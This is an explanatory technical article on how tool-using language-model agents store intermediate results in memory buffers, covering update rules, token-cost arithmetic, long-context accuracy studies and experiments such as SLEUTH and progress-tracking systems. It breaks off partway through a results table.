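# Persistent memory buffers in tool-using language-model agents: effects on multi-step reasoning, context length and reliability

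## What is a persistent memory buffer, and how does an agent use one?

A persistent memory buffer is a bounded store of text that a language-model agent writes to as it works and reads back at later steps. It holds intermediate results, which are facts the agent has found or worked out and may need again before it finishes. The store can be a short note included in every request to the model, a folder of small files, or a database that the agent searches. Engineers also use the overlapping terms "working memory", "scratchpad" and "notes".

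An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a prompt and either answers or calls a tool, such as a web search or a file reader. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. Anthropic's guide *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle. A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one model call and the action it produces.

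The model retains nothing about the task between calls, so the harness has to send everything again each time. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), an account of the coding agent Pi by its developers, describes the requests in order. The first contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. Each later request contains all of that plus every tool call and result so far, so the requests grow.

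The context window limits how much text a model can see in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, messages, tool results, tool definitions and the model's own output all count toward the limit, which is one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for its others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens.

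### How an early result drops out of view

An agent comparing suppliers of a machine part might make 20 tool calls, each returning 2,000 tokens, perhaps a web page with prices and shipping terms. It can record the useful facts from each result in a 40-token entry, such as "Supplier 7: $4.10 each at 1,000 units, ships in 12 days, bracket not included". The 20 entries total 800 tokens, one fiftieth of the 40,000 tokens in the full results.

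Any of the windows just mentioned could hold forty thousand tokens several times over, but the result of call 2 may still be missing at call 20. If the comparison is part of a much longer job, the whole history can outgrow the window, and the provider then rejects the request. More often, the harness prunes the history well before that point, because long prompts cost more and models recall less from them.

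Anthropic's *Context editing* documents one pruning rule. Once the prompt passes a threshold, 100,000 tokens by default, placeholder text replaces all but the three most recent tool results. The supplier agent would never reach that default, but a developer can lower it, and a sample configuration in the same documentation uses 30,000. At that setting, the prompt passes the threshold when the fifteenth result arrives, and placeholders replace the first twelve results all at once.

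Other harnesses use compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. A session can also end partway through the work. In its standard instructions for agents with a memory store, Anthropic tells the model to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment".

After the twelve results are cleared, the model can still see that it made the calls, and it can repeat them. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a worked guide published by Anthropic, describes clearing as one of the safest ways to recover space for this reason. The supplier agent can avoid repeating a call by keeping a 40-token entry in its buffer. Repeating the call would take another step and another 2,000 tokens, and it would work only if the page were still there and still showed the same price.

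### Write, update, evict, read

Four operations define a buffer. A write adds an entry, an update changes an existing one, and an eviction removes one to make room. A read returns stored text to the model's context.

In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, the store is a directory of files. The model writes with `create` and `insert`, updates with `str_replace`, evicts with `delete`, reads with `view`, and moves files with `rename`. The model only requests these operations. The developer's program carries them out on storage the developer controls, and it can reject a request or strip sensitive data from it first.

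The same thing in symbols: let *g* be the task, *m*ₜ the contents of the buffer at step *t*, and *h*ₜ the recent history that the harness still shows. The model chooses an action *a*ₜ, the tool returns an observation *o*ₜ, and the buffer changes:

$$a_t = \pi(g, m_t, h_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad |m_{t+1}| \le B$$

Here π is the model together with its instructions, *U* is the update rule, |*m*| is the length of the buffer in tokens and *B* is its maximum length. If the agent reads only part of the buffer at each step, that part replaces *m*ₜ in the first line. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives nearly the same pair of equations, with an extra term for any reward signal. Du also points out that they form a feedback loop, in which the agent's actions determine what enters the buffer and its contents then shape later actions.

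With *B* at 800 tokens, all 20 supplier entries fit and *U* only has to append. With *B* at 400, the buffer is full after ten entries, and every later write requires *U* to evict something, merge two entries or shorten them. Which entries the agent can safely drop depends on the task. If the buyer cares only about price, the agent needs to keep only the cheapest offer so far, replacing it when a lower quote arrives. If the buyer will trade price against delivery time but has not yet said how, the agent needs every offer that no other offer beats on both counts, which could be two entries or all 20.

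Du's ideal is for memory to be a sufficient statistic of the history, a term borrowed from statistics that here means a condensed record that lets the agent choose actions as well as it could with the full history. This is difficult because *U* has to select what to keep before the agent reaches the steps that need it.

*U* can be a fixed rule in the harness, such as "drop the oldest". It can also be the model itself, which issues memory commands when its instructions suggest it should. A few systems train the model to do this by rewarding storing and discarding along with its other actions. Du calls the choice among these options perhaps the most consequential and least discussed in memory system design.

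### From scratchpads to shipped features

Neural networks with an external memory go back to the mid-2010s, but the plain-text buffer starts with *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). They trained models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation into "a buffer that we call a 'scratchpad'", so that a model adding 29 and 57 first wrote down the 6 and the carried 1 and then looked back at them. Their experiments on running Python code used a context window of 1,024 tokens. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) added tools. Its agent alternated actions with written thoughts, which it used to extract facts from the results and track progress, and the whole history stayed in the prompt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent wrote itself a lesson after each failed attempt, and the number of stored lessons was capped, usually at between one and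 three, to fit the window. A few months later, *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) arranged memory in tiers like those of an operating system, with a small part always in view and a large part that the agent had to search. The models it listed had windows of 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. Developers now provide much of this as standard. Anthropic offers the memory tool and context editing, and its *Compaction overview* describes summaries that the model writes on the company's servers, either on request or at a token threshold. OpenAI offers compaction with the same two triggers. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compacts at 90% of the window by default and, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains, first warns the model to save what it needs. Older designs are also still in use. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) has a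 Reflexion memory of at most three entries.

### Four common forms

The simplest buffer is a window of recent turns. The harness keeps the last few steps word for word and drops the rest. With a window of three results, the supplier agent has only the results for suppliers 17, 18 and 19 when it makes its last call. Few harnesses rely on this alone. Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens, which Earendil estimates is 5 to 20 turns, and summarises everything older.

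That summary is an example of another form of buffer, a single note that the agent or harness rewrites. Each rewrite combines the old note and the new material into a new note of limited length. For the suppliers, it might be a running shortlist of 400 tokens. Every fact in the note passes through the model again at each rewrite, so any rewrite can lose a detail.

People can usually read such a note. Pi stores its summary as plain text, but OpenAI returns an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

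Storing facts as separate keyed entries avoids the rewriting. Each fact is stored under its own name, such as `supplier-07`, so the agent can change or delete it without touching the others. Files in a memory directory and rows in a database both work this way. But the agent has to choose names it will recognise later. It also has to notice when a new fact belongs under an existing name, or it will end up with two prices for the same supplier.

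A searchable log keeps everything outside the window. The supplier agent would have all 40,000 tokens on file and could search for "bracket" when brackets came up. The log hardly needs a size limit, since only search results enter the window. But the agent sees only what its query retrieves, and Du notes that the agent's latest input often makes a poor query. For example, answering a user who asks "Why did that crash?" requires the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

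Real systems mix these forms, and MemGPT contains most of them. Its prompt has a fixed-size block of notes that the model edits through function calls, followed by a queue of recent messages. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save important information. At 100%, it evicts enough messages to free perhaps half the window and summarizes them at the head of the queue. The evicted messages stay in a searchable log indefinitely. Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on questions about chats that spanned five earlier sessions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.3% correctly from a summary of those sessions and 93.4% when MemGPT let it search the full record. Both versions had a memory of the same conversations, so the test compares two forms of buffer and gives little evidence about whether having a buffer is better than having none.

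### Three things called buffer size

A "larger buffer" can mean an increase in any of three quantities. Window size is how much recent history the harness shows. Store size, the *B* of the update rule, is how much the buffer keeps. Read size is how much one read returns.

The supplier agent could have a window of three results (6,000 tokens), a store of 20 entries (800 tokens) and a read size of five entries (200 tokens). If the entry it needs ranks sixth in a search of the store, the agent won't read it. A larger read size would help, but a larger store would not. With a window of 20 results, all the results would stay in context and the agent would not need the store for this task.

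The products expose these as separate settings. The number of tool results that context editing keeps is a window size. For the memory tool, Anthropic advises developers to cap file size, which limits the store, and to consider separately capping the characters returned by one `view`, which limits the read. In Reflexion, the store and read limits are the same because all the stored lessons go into the prompt every time. MemGPT's log has no fixed store size, and its searches return results a page at a time so that a single read cannot overflow the context window.

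### Facts for one task, lessons for the next

An entry in a memory buffer can be a fact stored within a task or a lesson carried between tasks, and the two require different evidence. "Supplier 7 quotes $4.10" is a fact that matters until the buyer places the order. "Distributors' list prices leave out shipping, so ask for the delivered price" is a lesson that is useful the next time the agent buys anything.

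One research agent has separate stores for short-term and long-term notes. Its `record_finding` tool holds notes for the current session only, while its memory tool writes files that later sessions can open. These files may contain plain findings as well as lessons. Other systems use a single store for both purposes. When a prompt nears the threshold for clearing context, the model gets a warning and can copy results into its memory files for use later in the same task. The files remain available to later sessions unless someone deletes them.

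Reflexion falls between the two, because its lessons pass from one attempt to the next at the same task, after the environment has reset. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, and the agent completed 130 of them over 12 rounds of attempts. A plain ReAct agent that also got repeated attempts but stored no lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. This is good evidence that written lessons help an agent that can retry a task, but it doesn't show whether noting down supplier 2's price helps an agent that gets a single run.

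A bad entry can also do more damage the longer it lasts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Always-On Agents* that developers usually build and test agents as if each task were self-contained, with everything the agent learned discarded when the task ends. A wrong price in that kind of buffer can spoil one purchase, but a wrong lesson in a persistent store can affect every later purchase, and checking the current prompt will not reveal where the error came from.

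## Why store results instead of keeping the whole history in view?

The supplier agent has room to keep all 20 results in view, so if it works from notes instead, it loses detail it could have kept. In return, it costs much less to run. Whether its answers also improve depends on the task, and the evidence is mixed.

### The price of rereading

Suppose the agent's instruction is 1,000 tokens long and each step adds a 2,000-token tool result to the history. If the whole history stays in the prompt, the prompt grows from 1,000 tokens at step 1 to 3,000 at step 2 and 39,000 at step 20. The 20 prompts total 400,000 tokens, ten times the 40,000 that the tools returned.

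The harness could instead show the instruction, the latest result in full and a 40-token entry for every result so far. Over 20 steps, the model would read the instruction 20 times (20,000 tokens) and each of the first 19 results once (38,000 tokens). The entries would add 40 tokens at step 2, 80 at step 3 and so on up to 760 at step 20, or 7,600 in all. The total would be 65,600 tokens.

For *n* steps, with an instruction of *I* tokens, results of *r* tokens and entries of *e* tokens, the totals are:

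$$\text{full history} = nI + r\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

$$\text{latest result and notes} = nI + r(n-1) + e\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With the full history, the model reads result 1 at *n* − 1 later steps, result 2 at *n* − 2 and so on, and those counts sum to *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The number of tokens it reads therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. With the numbers used here, the total is exactly 1,000*n*² tokens, so a job with twice as many steps uses four times as many tokens. The total for the version with notes also has a squared term, but with 40 tokens in place of 2,000. Once a store reaches its maximum size, the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

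Prompt caching lets a provider charge less for tokens it has already processed. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of internal values for every token, called the key-value cache. The provider can save these values and reuse them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI lists $10 per million input tokens for Astra, with separate rates for cache reads and writes. At the $10 rate, the 20 steps cost $4.00 with the full history and $0.66 with notes.

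Suppose that a reused token costs a tenth as much as an ordinary one and that caching it costs nothing extra. Only 39,000 of the 400,000 tokens in the full history are new to the model, so the price falls to that of 75,100 ordinary tokens. The version with notes contains 39,760 new tokens, because the model still has to read every result once, and its price falls to that of 42,344. Caching therefore shrinks the difference in price from sixfold to less than twofold. The difference widens again on longer jobs, because caching reduces the squared term but doesn't remove it.

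| Steps | Full history | Latest result and notes | Full history, cached | Latest result and notes, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400,000 | 65,600 | 75,100 | 42,344 |
| 40 | 1,600,000 | 149,200 | 231,100 | 87,424 |
| 100 | 10,000,000 | 496,000 | 1,179,100 | 232,264 |

The saving also depends on the prompt's opening staying the same. Appending entries leaves the opening unchanged, but if an agent rewrites a summary near the top, the model has to process everything from that point on again.

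The model also has to process text that the agent fetches back from storage. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KVMEM* that this repeats work the model did when the text first arrived. Their system stores the values the model computed then and reloads the relevant ones at each step. With this system, the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 48.4% of a set of long programming tasks, compared with 43.8% with compaction alone.

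### How well models use a long prompt

Caching does not shorten the prompt, which still contains all 39,000 tokens at step 20, and models use long prompts unevenly. In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported that models did worse when the information they needed was in the middle of the prompt, a finding now known as "lost in the middle". *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites it as background, along with a later test in which most models could effectively use no more than half their advertised window.

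*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) studied length more carefully. The researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked 18 models about it. They kept the sentence and the question fixed and added only irrelevant text, which separated the effect of length from the difficulty of the question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less alike in meaning. Adding a single near-miss lowered it further. For instance, when the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, the near-miss gave advice from a college professor. Moving the sentence to any of 11 positions made no notable difference, so in this test length still lowered accuracy even though placing the sentence in the middle no longer did.

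The best models of 2026 do far better at plain recall. In one test, MRCR, a model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight such requests, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. The blogger Willison took this as a sign that OpenAI may have solved a lasting problem with such models.

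On tasks with more steps, scores still fall as the input grows. GraphWalks tests whether a model can trace connections in a large network of labelled points. According to Agentpedia, a secondary site that quotes Anthropic's system card of June 2026, the company's Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it only had to find a point's immediate parents. When it had to search outward from a starting point through several layers, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Hong and colleagues note that a longer input in this test also means a bigger network and a harder search, so the decline isn't due to length alone.

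Qin and colleagues tried to measure what else makes a long input hard. They collected 6,550 questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, located the evidence for each answer and tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of their measures is dispersion, the share of all irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

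Here *L* is the length of the text, *S* the length of the evidence and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Scores dropped sharply as texts got longer when the evidence was scattered, but stayed fairly steady when it was all in one place.

The supplier comparison is an extreme case of scattered evidence. If the 40 useful tokens sit in the middle of each 2,000-token result, the full history has a dispersion of about 0.93. In the notes, the same facts form one 800-token block, so the dispersion is zero. A buffer therefore changes both where the evidence lies and how much text surrounds it. However, the study measured associations within a fixed set of questions and did not test whether moving the evidence improved scores.

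Contradictions may matter more than distance. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on looking up a value for a key. Neutral filler barely affected four of them, which stayed 97% to 100% accurate. Adding a single statement that gave the same key a different value multiplied the error rate by 9 to 110. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to Astra, but such contradictions are common in agent histories. If the agent checks supplier 7 twice and the price has changed, the full history contains both prices. A buffer also contains both if the agent adds the new price without deleting the old one.

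All of these tests give the model a finished text, but an agent builds up its own history, including its failures. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this history affects web-search agents. The agents usually failed by stopping too early. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, 53.4% of runs with the open model Qwen3.5-397B ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its own reasoning. These runs ended long before the context window was full. Agents stopped early more often when their histories held more failed attempts, and telling them to keep searching lowered the rate only to 53.0%.

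Replacing old history with a summary reduced the rate of such endings to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 46.6%. The agents also made 57.7 tool calls per question instead of 21.7, so the gain came at least partly from searching longer. Xia and colleagues describe the shorter history as a way of getting the agent to spend more effort. However, 38% of runs now ended without any answer.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found evidence against shortening an agent's history. It compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps using their natural history, a compressed version, and a version padded with extra text. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the natural history and about 50% with the compressed one. Padding lowered success, but the decline per doubling was about the same as with the natural history. The agents seem to have failed because they had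 to carry out many dependent steps, and compressing their history made this worse.

These results can both be right. A search agent loses little, and may even benefit, when a summary drops its dead ends, whereas an agent partway through a long calculation needs particular values from earlier steps. If that explains the difference, a short history helps only when it contains everything the next steps depend on.

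### How little memory reasoning needs

In theory, that can be very little. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to erase their finished work. The model writes a marker when it starts a sub-problem, works through it, writes a second marker followed by the answer, and closes with a third. An ordinary program then deletes the working and the markers and keeps the answer:

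$$\text{context} + \text{working} + \text{answer} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{context} + \text{answer}$$

Sub-problems can nest, as function calls do in a computer program. Suppose the model is testing whether a logical formula has a solution. It sets one variable to true, explores everything that follows, and finds a contradiction. It can then keep only the result, that "true" failed, and discard the pages of reasoning that led there.

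Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough for any computation. Suppose a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, runs for *T* steps using at most *S* cells of memory. A fixed transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can reproduce the result by generating a number of tokens proportional to *T* while keeping its context within a constant multiple of *S*. A model that keeps everything it writes needs a context proportional to *T*. Many computations reuse the same memory, so *S* can be far smaller than *T*.

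The proof depends on when the model compresses. If it rewrote its memory after every token, the context would stay short but the rewriting would multiply the running time by up to *S*. It therefore waits until the text is more than twice as long as the compressed state would be. Call the length of the *i*-th compressed state *s*ᵢ, and let *k*ᵢ be the number of new tokens written just before it. The rule says that

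$$s_{i-1} + k_i > 2s_i$$

Over all the compressions, then, the compressed states together are shorter than the starting text plus all the new tokens, so the rewriting at most roughly doubles the work. The context peaks at about 3*S*, with up to 2*S* of old text and *S* of new state.

In the experiments, erasing cut the longest context for one family of ten-variable logic problems from 151,661 tokens to 649. A model with 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window solved 97% of five-house Einstein puzzles with erasing and 25% without it. In these puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and who owns the fish.

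The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The small models also learned from worked solutions in which an algorithm had already marked what they could erase. No such algorithm exists for comparing suppliers, so an agent has to judge which parts of a web page it no longer needs.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, left that judgement to the model. They had it reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, a program cleared the context and started a new chunk with the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 or so tokens of the old chunk, word for word. Five chunks give about 24,000 tokens of reasoning, 8,000 from the first and 4,000 new ones from each of the others. Nobody told the model what to carry over, but rewards for correct final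 answers taught it to put what it would need near the end of each chunk.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one trained to reason for 24,000 tokens with everything in view. Chunking saves computation because attention compares each new token with every earlier token in the context. Reasoning 12 times as long therefore takes about 144 times as much attention computation in a growing context, but only about 12 times as much in fixed chunks. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on a single H100 chip takes 27 months with the growing context and 7 months with chunks. This saving is smaller than attention alone would suggest. Chunking also adds some computation at each boundary, where the model must recompute the cached values of the carried-over tokens because they now follow different text.

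Large models can often work like this without special training. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) restricted the attention of an off-the-shelf Qwen3-14B to the question and the most recent tokens of its own reasoning. The smallest window at which the model kept 75% of its full accuracy was 70 tokens on GSM8K (school arithmetic), 400 on the harder problems of MATH-500, and 900 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Correct solutions ran to roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens or more, respectively.

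The tokens the model could see had to be recent. When it saw the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its accuracy, and the last result is worse than guessing. A good solution apparently restates what it needs as it goes along, so the last few lines are almost enough to continue from.

Nadgir and colleagues trained a smaller model to solve equations and found that its accuracy depended on how often it restated the current equation. It got 97.3% right when it wrote out the equation after every operation, but only 58.7% when it just listed the operations, which was barely better than answering with no reasoning. But when the experimenters inserted random operations into the working, the model that restated the equation every time did worse than the one that never did, because it tended to continue from the latest equation even when that equation was wrong.

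The Qwen3 result needs to be read cautiously. Losing a quarter of the model's accuracy is serious. A restricted attention window may also let some older information through, since the cached values of recent tokens can reflect text that has left the window. The Markovian Thinker recomputes those values and so gives a stricter test. Most importantly for agents, every fact needed to solve one of these problems is in the question, which always stays in view. The supplier agent gets its facts from tools partway through the job, and a 900-token window would not hold even one tool result.

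A short written state can also improve accuracy. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) had models write several attempts at a problem in parallel, condense them into a short summary, and start again from the summary alone. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, this scored 11 percentage points higher than one long chain of reasoning with as many tokens as the longest path through the parallel process. That comparison doesn't count the extra computation used by the parallel attempts. Improving a single draft over several rounds also beat the long chain, though it took longer.

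### Finding one entry among thousands

An agent with a large store has to find the right entry when it needs it. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, compares two ways of doing so. Let a page be as much text as the model can read in one call, and let the store contain *N* pages. Without any information about what is where, the agent has to scan, which takes (*N* + 1)/2 reads on average and *N* at worst. With an index arranged as a tree, in which each index page points to *b* others, it needs at most

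$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

reads. For 10,000 pages and an index with 100 pointers per page, that is three reads instead of about 5,000.

The gap in tokens is wider still for an agent that keeps each page it opens in its history, because it rereads all of them at every later step, as in the supplier example. In Mainen's experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, searched for one key among random numbers paired with random strings, with ten pairs to a page. With 2,000 pairs, a typical search used 913,983 tokens without an index and 5,950 with one.

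When pages are sorted, an index saves fewer reads for a stronger model. Given 50 sorted pages and no index, GPT-5.4 found the right one in about five reads by repeatedly halving the range, while GPT-4o-mini lost track and needed 21. With an index, each needed one read. The benefit also depends on the index being correct. When Mainen shuffled its entries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 500 pairs fell from 94% to 58%, lower than with no index.

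A different problem appeared when the stored text looked familiar. Mainen replaced the random strings with one-sentence encyclopedia facts and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index of sections and then pages. With 200 facts in the store, the model's accuracy fell to 27%. In most runs it never opened a page of facts. It produced plausible answers from its training and kept calling tools until it used up its 100,000-token allowance.

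Mainen blames familiarity, because the same two-level index worked well for random strings and plain numbers. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the model answered every question about the same 200 facts correctly with a one-level index. The trouble seems to arise when a model already has a likely answer from training and needs several steps to check it. Nobody has shown that newer models behave this way, as the GPT-5.4 runs used only random strings. The supplier agent would be at risk if it were buying a well-known product whose usual price appeared in the model's training data. Mainen's remedy is to have the model build the index and an ordinary program do the lookups.

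### What a shortened history cannot recover

An index can lead the agent only to what the store contains. Chai and colleagues express the resulting limit in one line. Let *H* be a history and *C*(*H*) the shortened version that replaces it. If the shortening loses anything, there are two histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If two different histories are shortened to the same text and only that text is kept, the model receives the same input for both. It therefore cannot reliably answer any later question whose answer depends on which history occurred.

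Suppose supplier 7's page lists a two-year warranty in one history and no warranty in the other, but the agent's entry records only the price, the delivery time and the missing bracket. The entry is then identical in both histories. If both were equally likely and the buyer later asks about the warranty, no model, however capable, can answer correctly more than half the time from the entry alone.

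When a note is shorter than the history it replaces, many different histories must share the same note. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᴸ possible histories of *L* tokens but only *V*ᴮ possible notes of *B* tokens, so each note stands for *V*ᴸ⁻ᴮ histories on average. A bigger buffer lowers this number, but the average reaches one only when the note is as long as the history.

Many of these collisions are harmless. A buyer who cares only about price, for instance, makes the same purchase after any two histories with the same cheapest offer. PENCIL's proof relies on such harmless collisions. Its compressed state must lead to the same next token as the full text, and two histories that share a state must still share one after the same text is added to both. A Turing machine has such a state because its tape and current position determine everything it does next, but an agent working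 for a person rarely has one because the person can always ask something new.

The agent can still go back to the source by repeating the call or searching a log of the original results. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, for example, Astra can search earlier context windows for details that its notes left out. But the agent needs a reason to look, such as a question about the warranty, which it can see its entry doesn't mention. If the page also said that supplier 7 will stop making the part in March, and nobody asks about that, nothing in the entry would prompt the agent to check.

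## Do stored intermediate results make multi-step reasoning more accurate?

Storing findings from the current task usually makes an agent more accurate, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Its size depends largely on what the agent stores. It also depends on what each study compares, because some studies add notes to a history that the agent can still see in full, and others replace that history with notes.

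### Notes on top of a full history

In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) tested SLEUTH, a system in which the agent writes structured notes after every tool call. The notes begin with confirmed facts, each with the title of its source page. They then list hypotheses, or possible answers, each with a confidence level and the facts for and against it. They end with open questions, each with search terms and a priority. For its next search, the agent uses the terms attached to its highest-priority question.

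One test question was who won the Indy car race in the largest city of the home state of the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano*. Answering it requires four linked facts: Charles Mingus made the album, Mingus came from Arizona, Arizona's largest city is Phoenix, and Mario Andretti won the race there. The SLEUTH agent recorded each fact as it found it and answered in 11 steps. A ReAct agent retrieved the same four pages, but it looked up Mingus's biography and Arizona's largest city again and ran out of its 20 steps.

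The SLEUTH and ReAct agents both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools and step limit, and differed only in their instructions. SLEUTH therefore adds notes without removing any history. Context space was never a problem, since the ReAct agent used about 51,000 tokens on a four-link question, summed over ten steps.

The questions came from MuSiQue, a set built by chaining simpler questions together. ReAct answered 54.6% of two-link questions correctly, 52.0% of three-link questions and 42.0% of four-link questions. SLEUTH answered 66.5%, 63.7% and 53.1% correctly, which is 11.9, 11.7 and 11.1 points higher. The 95% interval for the four-link margin runs from 7.2 to 15.3 points.

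Liu describes an advantage that grows with difficulty, but these margins are flat, partly because of the scoring. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, and SLEUTH instructs its agent to copy the answer word for word from its stored facts. ReAct gave the right answer with extra words around it on 13.3% of two-link questions, compared with 8.1% for SLEUTH. On four-link questions, the figure was 4.4% for both. Under a softer score, which gives partial credit for shared words, the margins grow with chain length, from 6.6 to 8.0 to 11.9 points. So the notes probably do help more on longer chains, and some of their apparent benefit on short ones comes from leaving out extra words.

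Liu also tried simpler kinds of notes on the four-link questions. An agent with a free-form scratchpad scored 41.7%, no better than ReAct, and one that had to summarise what it knew before every action scored 42.2%. An agent with only a list of sourced facts scored 49.9%. Adding either hypotheses or open questions to the facts lowered the score slightly, but using all three raised it to 53.1%. The full version led on all five question sets that Liu used, but here it beat facts alone by only about 13 questions out of 405, so the evidence for listing sourced facts is stronger than the evidence for adding hypotheses and open questions.

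The agent also has to maintain the notes. Given the same instructions, another model, GLM-5, followed the format at only about 15% of its steps and scored 29.9% on four-link questions, below the 37.8% it scored with plain ReAct. Liu then adapted the prompt and had a program reject any response without proper notes, which raised compliance to about 99% and the score to 48.9%. Rejected responses did not count against the 20-step limit.

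A SLEUTH agent never deletes a confirmed fact, so it can get stuck on one that is true but irrelevant. One question depended on where a man had gone to work during the California gold rush. The agent confirmed that Samuel Brannan worked in San Francisco and then searched for neighbouring cities. The question was about Sacramento, which Brannan founded, but the agent never considered it.

### Knowing when to stop

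SLEUTH scored 53.1% with some help. Without that help, the agent scored 49.1% on four-link questions and ran out of steps on 24.7% of them, compared with 17.8% for ReAct. The store improved the answers but also lengthened the search.

This happens because the notes nearly always contain something left to check. In a chained question, answering one open question raises the next. An agent that has marked its best hypothesis "medium" has a reason to search again, and the format doesn't define how much evidence is enough.

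Liu's remedy is a message from the harness. Once the agent has used 14 of its 20 steps and has at least two confirmed facts, the harness tells it to answer from its notes without searching further. Liu tried other timings too:

| Prompt to answer | Correct | Ran out of steps | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Step 8 | 51.4% | 2.7% | 52.8% |
| Step 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
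| Step 12 | 52.1% | 8.4% | 56.9% |
| Step 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Step 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| ReAct, no notes or prompt | 42.0% | 17.8% | 51.1% |

Any point from step 10 to step 14 works about equally well. Liu picked step 14 using these same questions, so 53.1% may be slightly too high.

The gap in the last column, 64.6% against 51.1%, overstates how much the notes improved the agent's reasoning. An agent that answers only when it is sure leaves the hard questions blank, which raises its accuracy on the rest. If blanks count as wrong, accuracy is 49.1% with the notes and 42.0% without them.

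In 92% of the runs that ran out of steps, the correct answer was already somewhere in the history. Liu concludes that the agent finds the answer and then fails to commit to it, but the table suggests that this explains only some of the failures. Prompting at step 14 reduced the share of unanswered questions by 13.6 points but raised the share of correct answers by only 4.0, so fewer than a third of the extra answers were right. An agent can retrieve a page that contains the answer without recognizing it.

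The same message barely changed ReAct's score, which went from 42.0% to 42.2%. So about 7 points of SLEUTH's 11.1-point margin come from the notes alone and 4 from the message, which helps only when there are notes to answer from. An agent that searched freely and left organising until the end, checking its chain of facts just before answering, scored 42.5%, only slightly better than ReAct.

### Recording facts and recording progress

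An agent can have every fact it needs, such as "Supplier 7 quotes $4.10", and still lose track of what it has left to do. A record of progress, such as "Twelve suppliers checked, eight to go", shows how much work remains.

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 tasks in which an agent searches a software repository for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that fit a description, such as source files, tests or documentation. The agent completes a task only if a checking program accepts the full number of different items. With GPT-4.1, the ordinary agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, and most of its submissions were repeats. When the harness prevented it from stopping early, it completed 38.9%.

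Keeping a record of which search pages the agent had visited raised success to 44.4%. Also filtering out repeat submissions did not improve it. The full system also stored items that the agent had seen but not yet submitted, and linked them to the checker's count of accepted items. Its success rate was 72.2%, which is 27.8 points higher (95% interval 13.9 to 41.7).

A list of visited pages saves the agent from rereading them, but only the full record shows which items on those pages still need submitting. However, the program also acts on the record. It moves a repeated search to the next unseen page, removes duplicates from a submission and can put forward items the agent has already seen. Some of the 27.8-point gain therefore comes from work the program did for the model, and the experiment does not show how much the model would gain from only reading the record.

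Another of their comparisons suggests that a strong model could use such a record well. Cai and colleagues gave agents a general log of their observations, actions, submissions and visited pages, and left the models to make use of it:

| Model | No log | General log | Full progress system |
|---|---|---|---|
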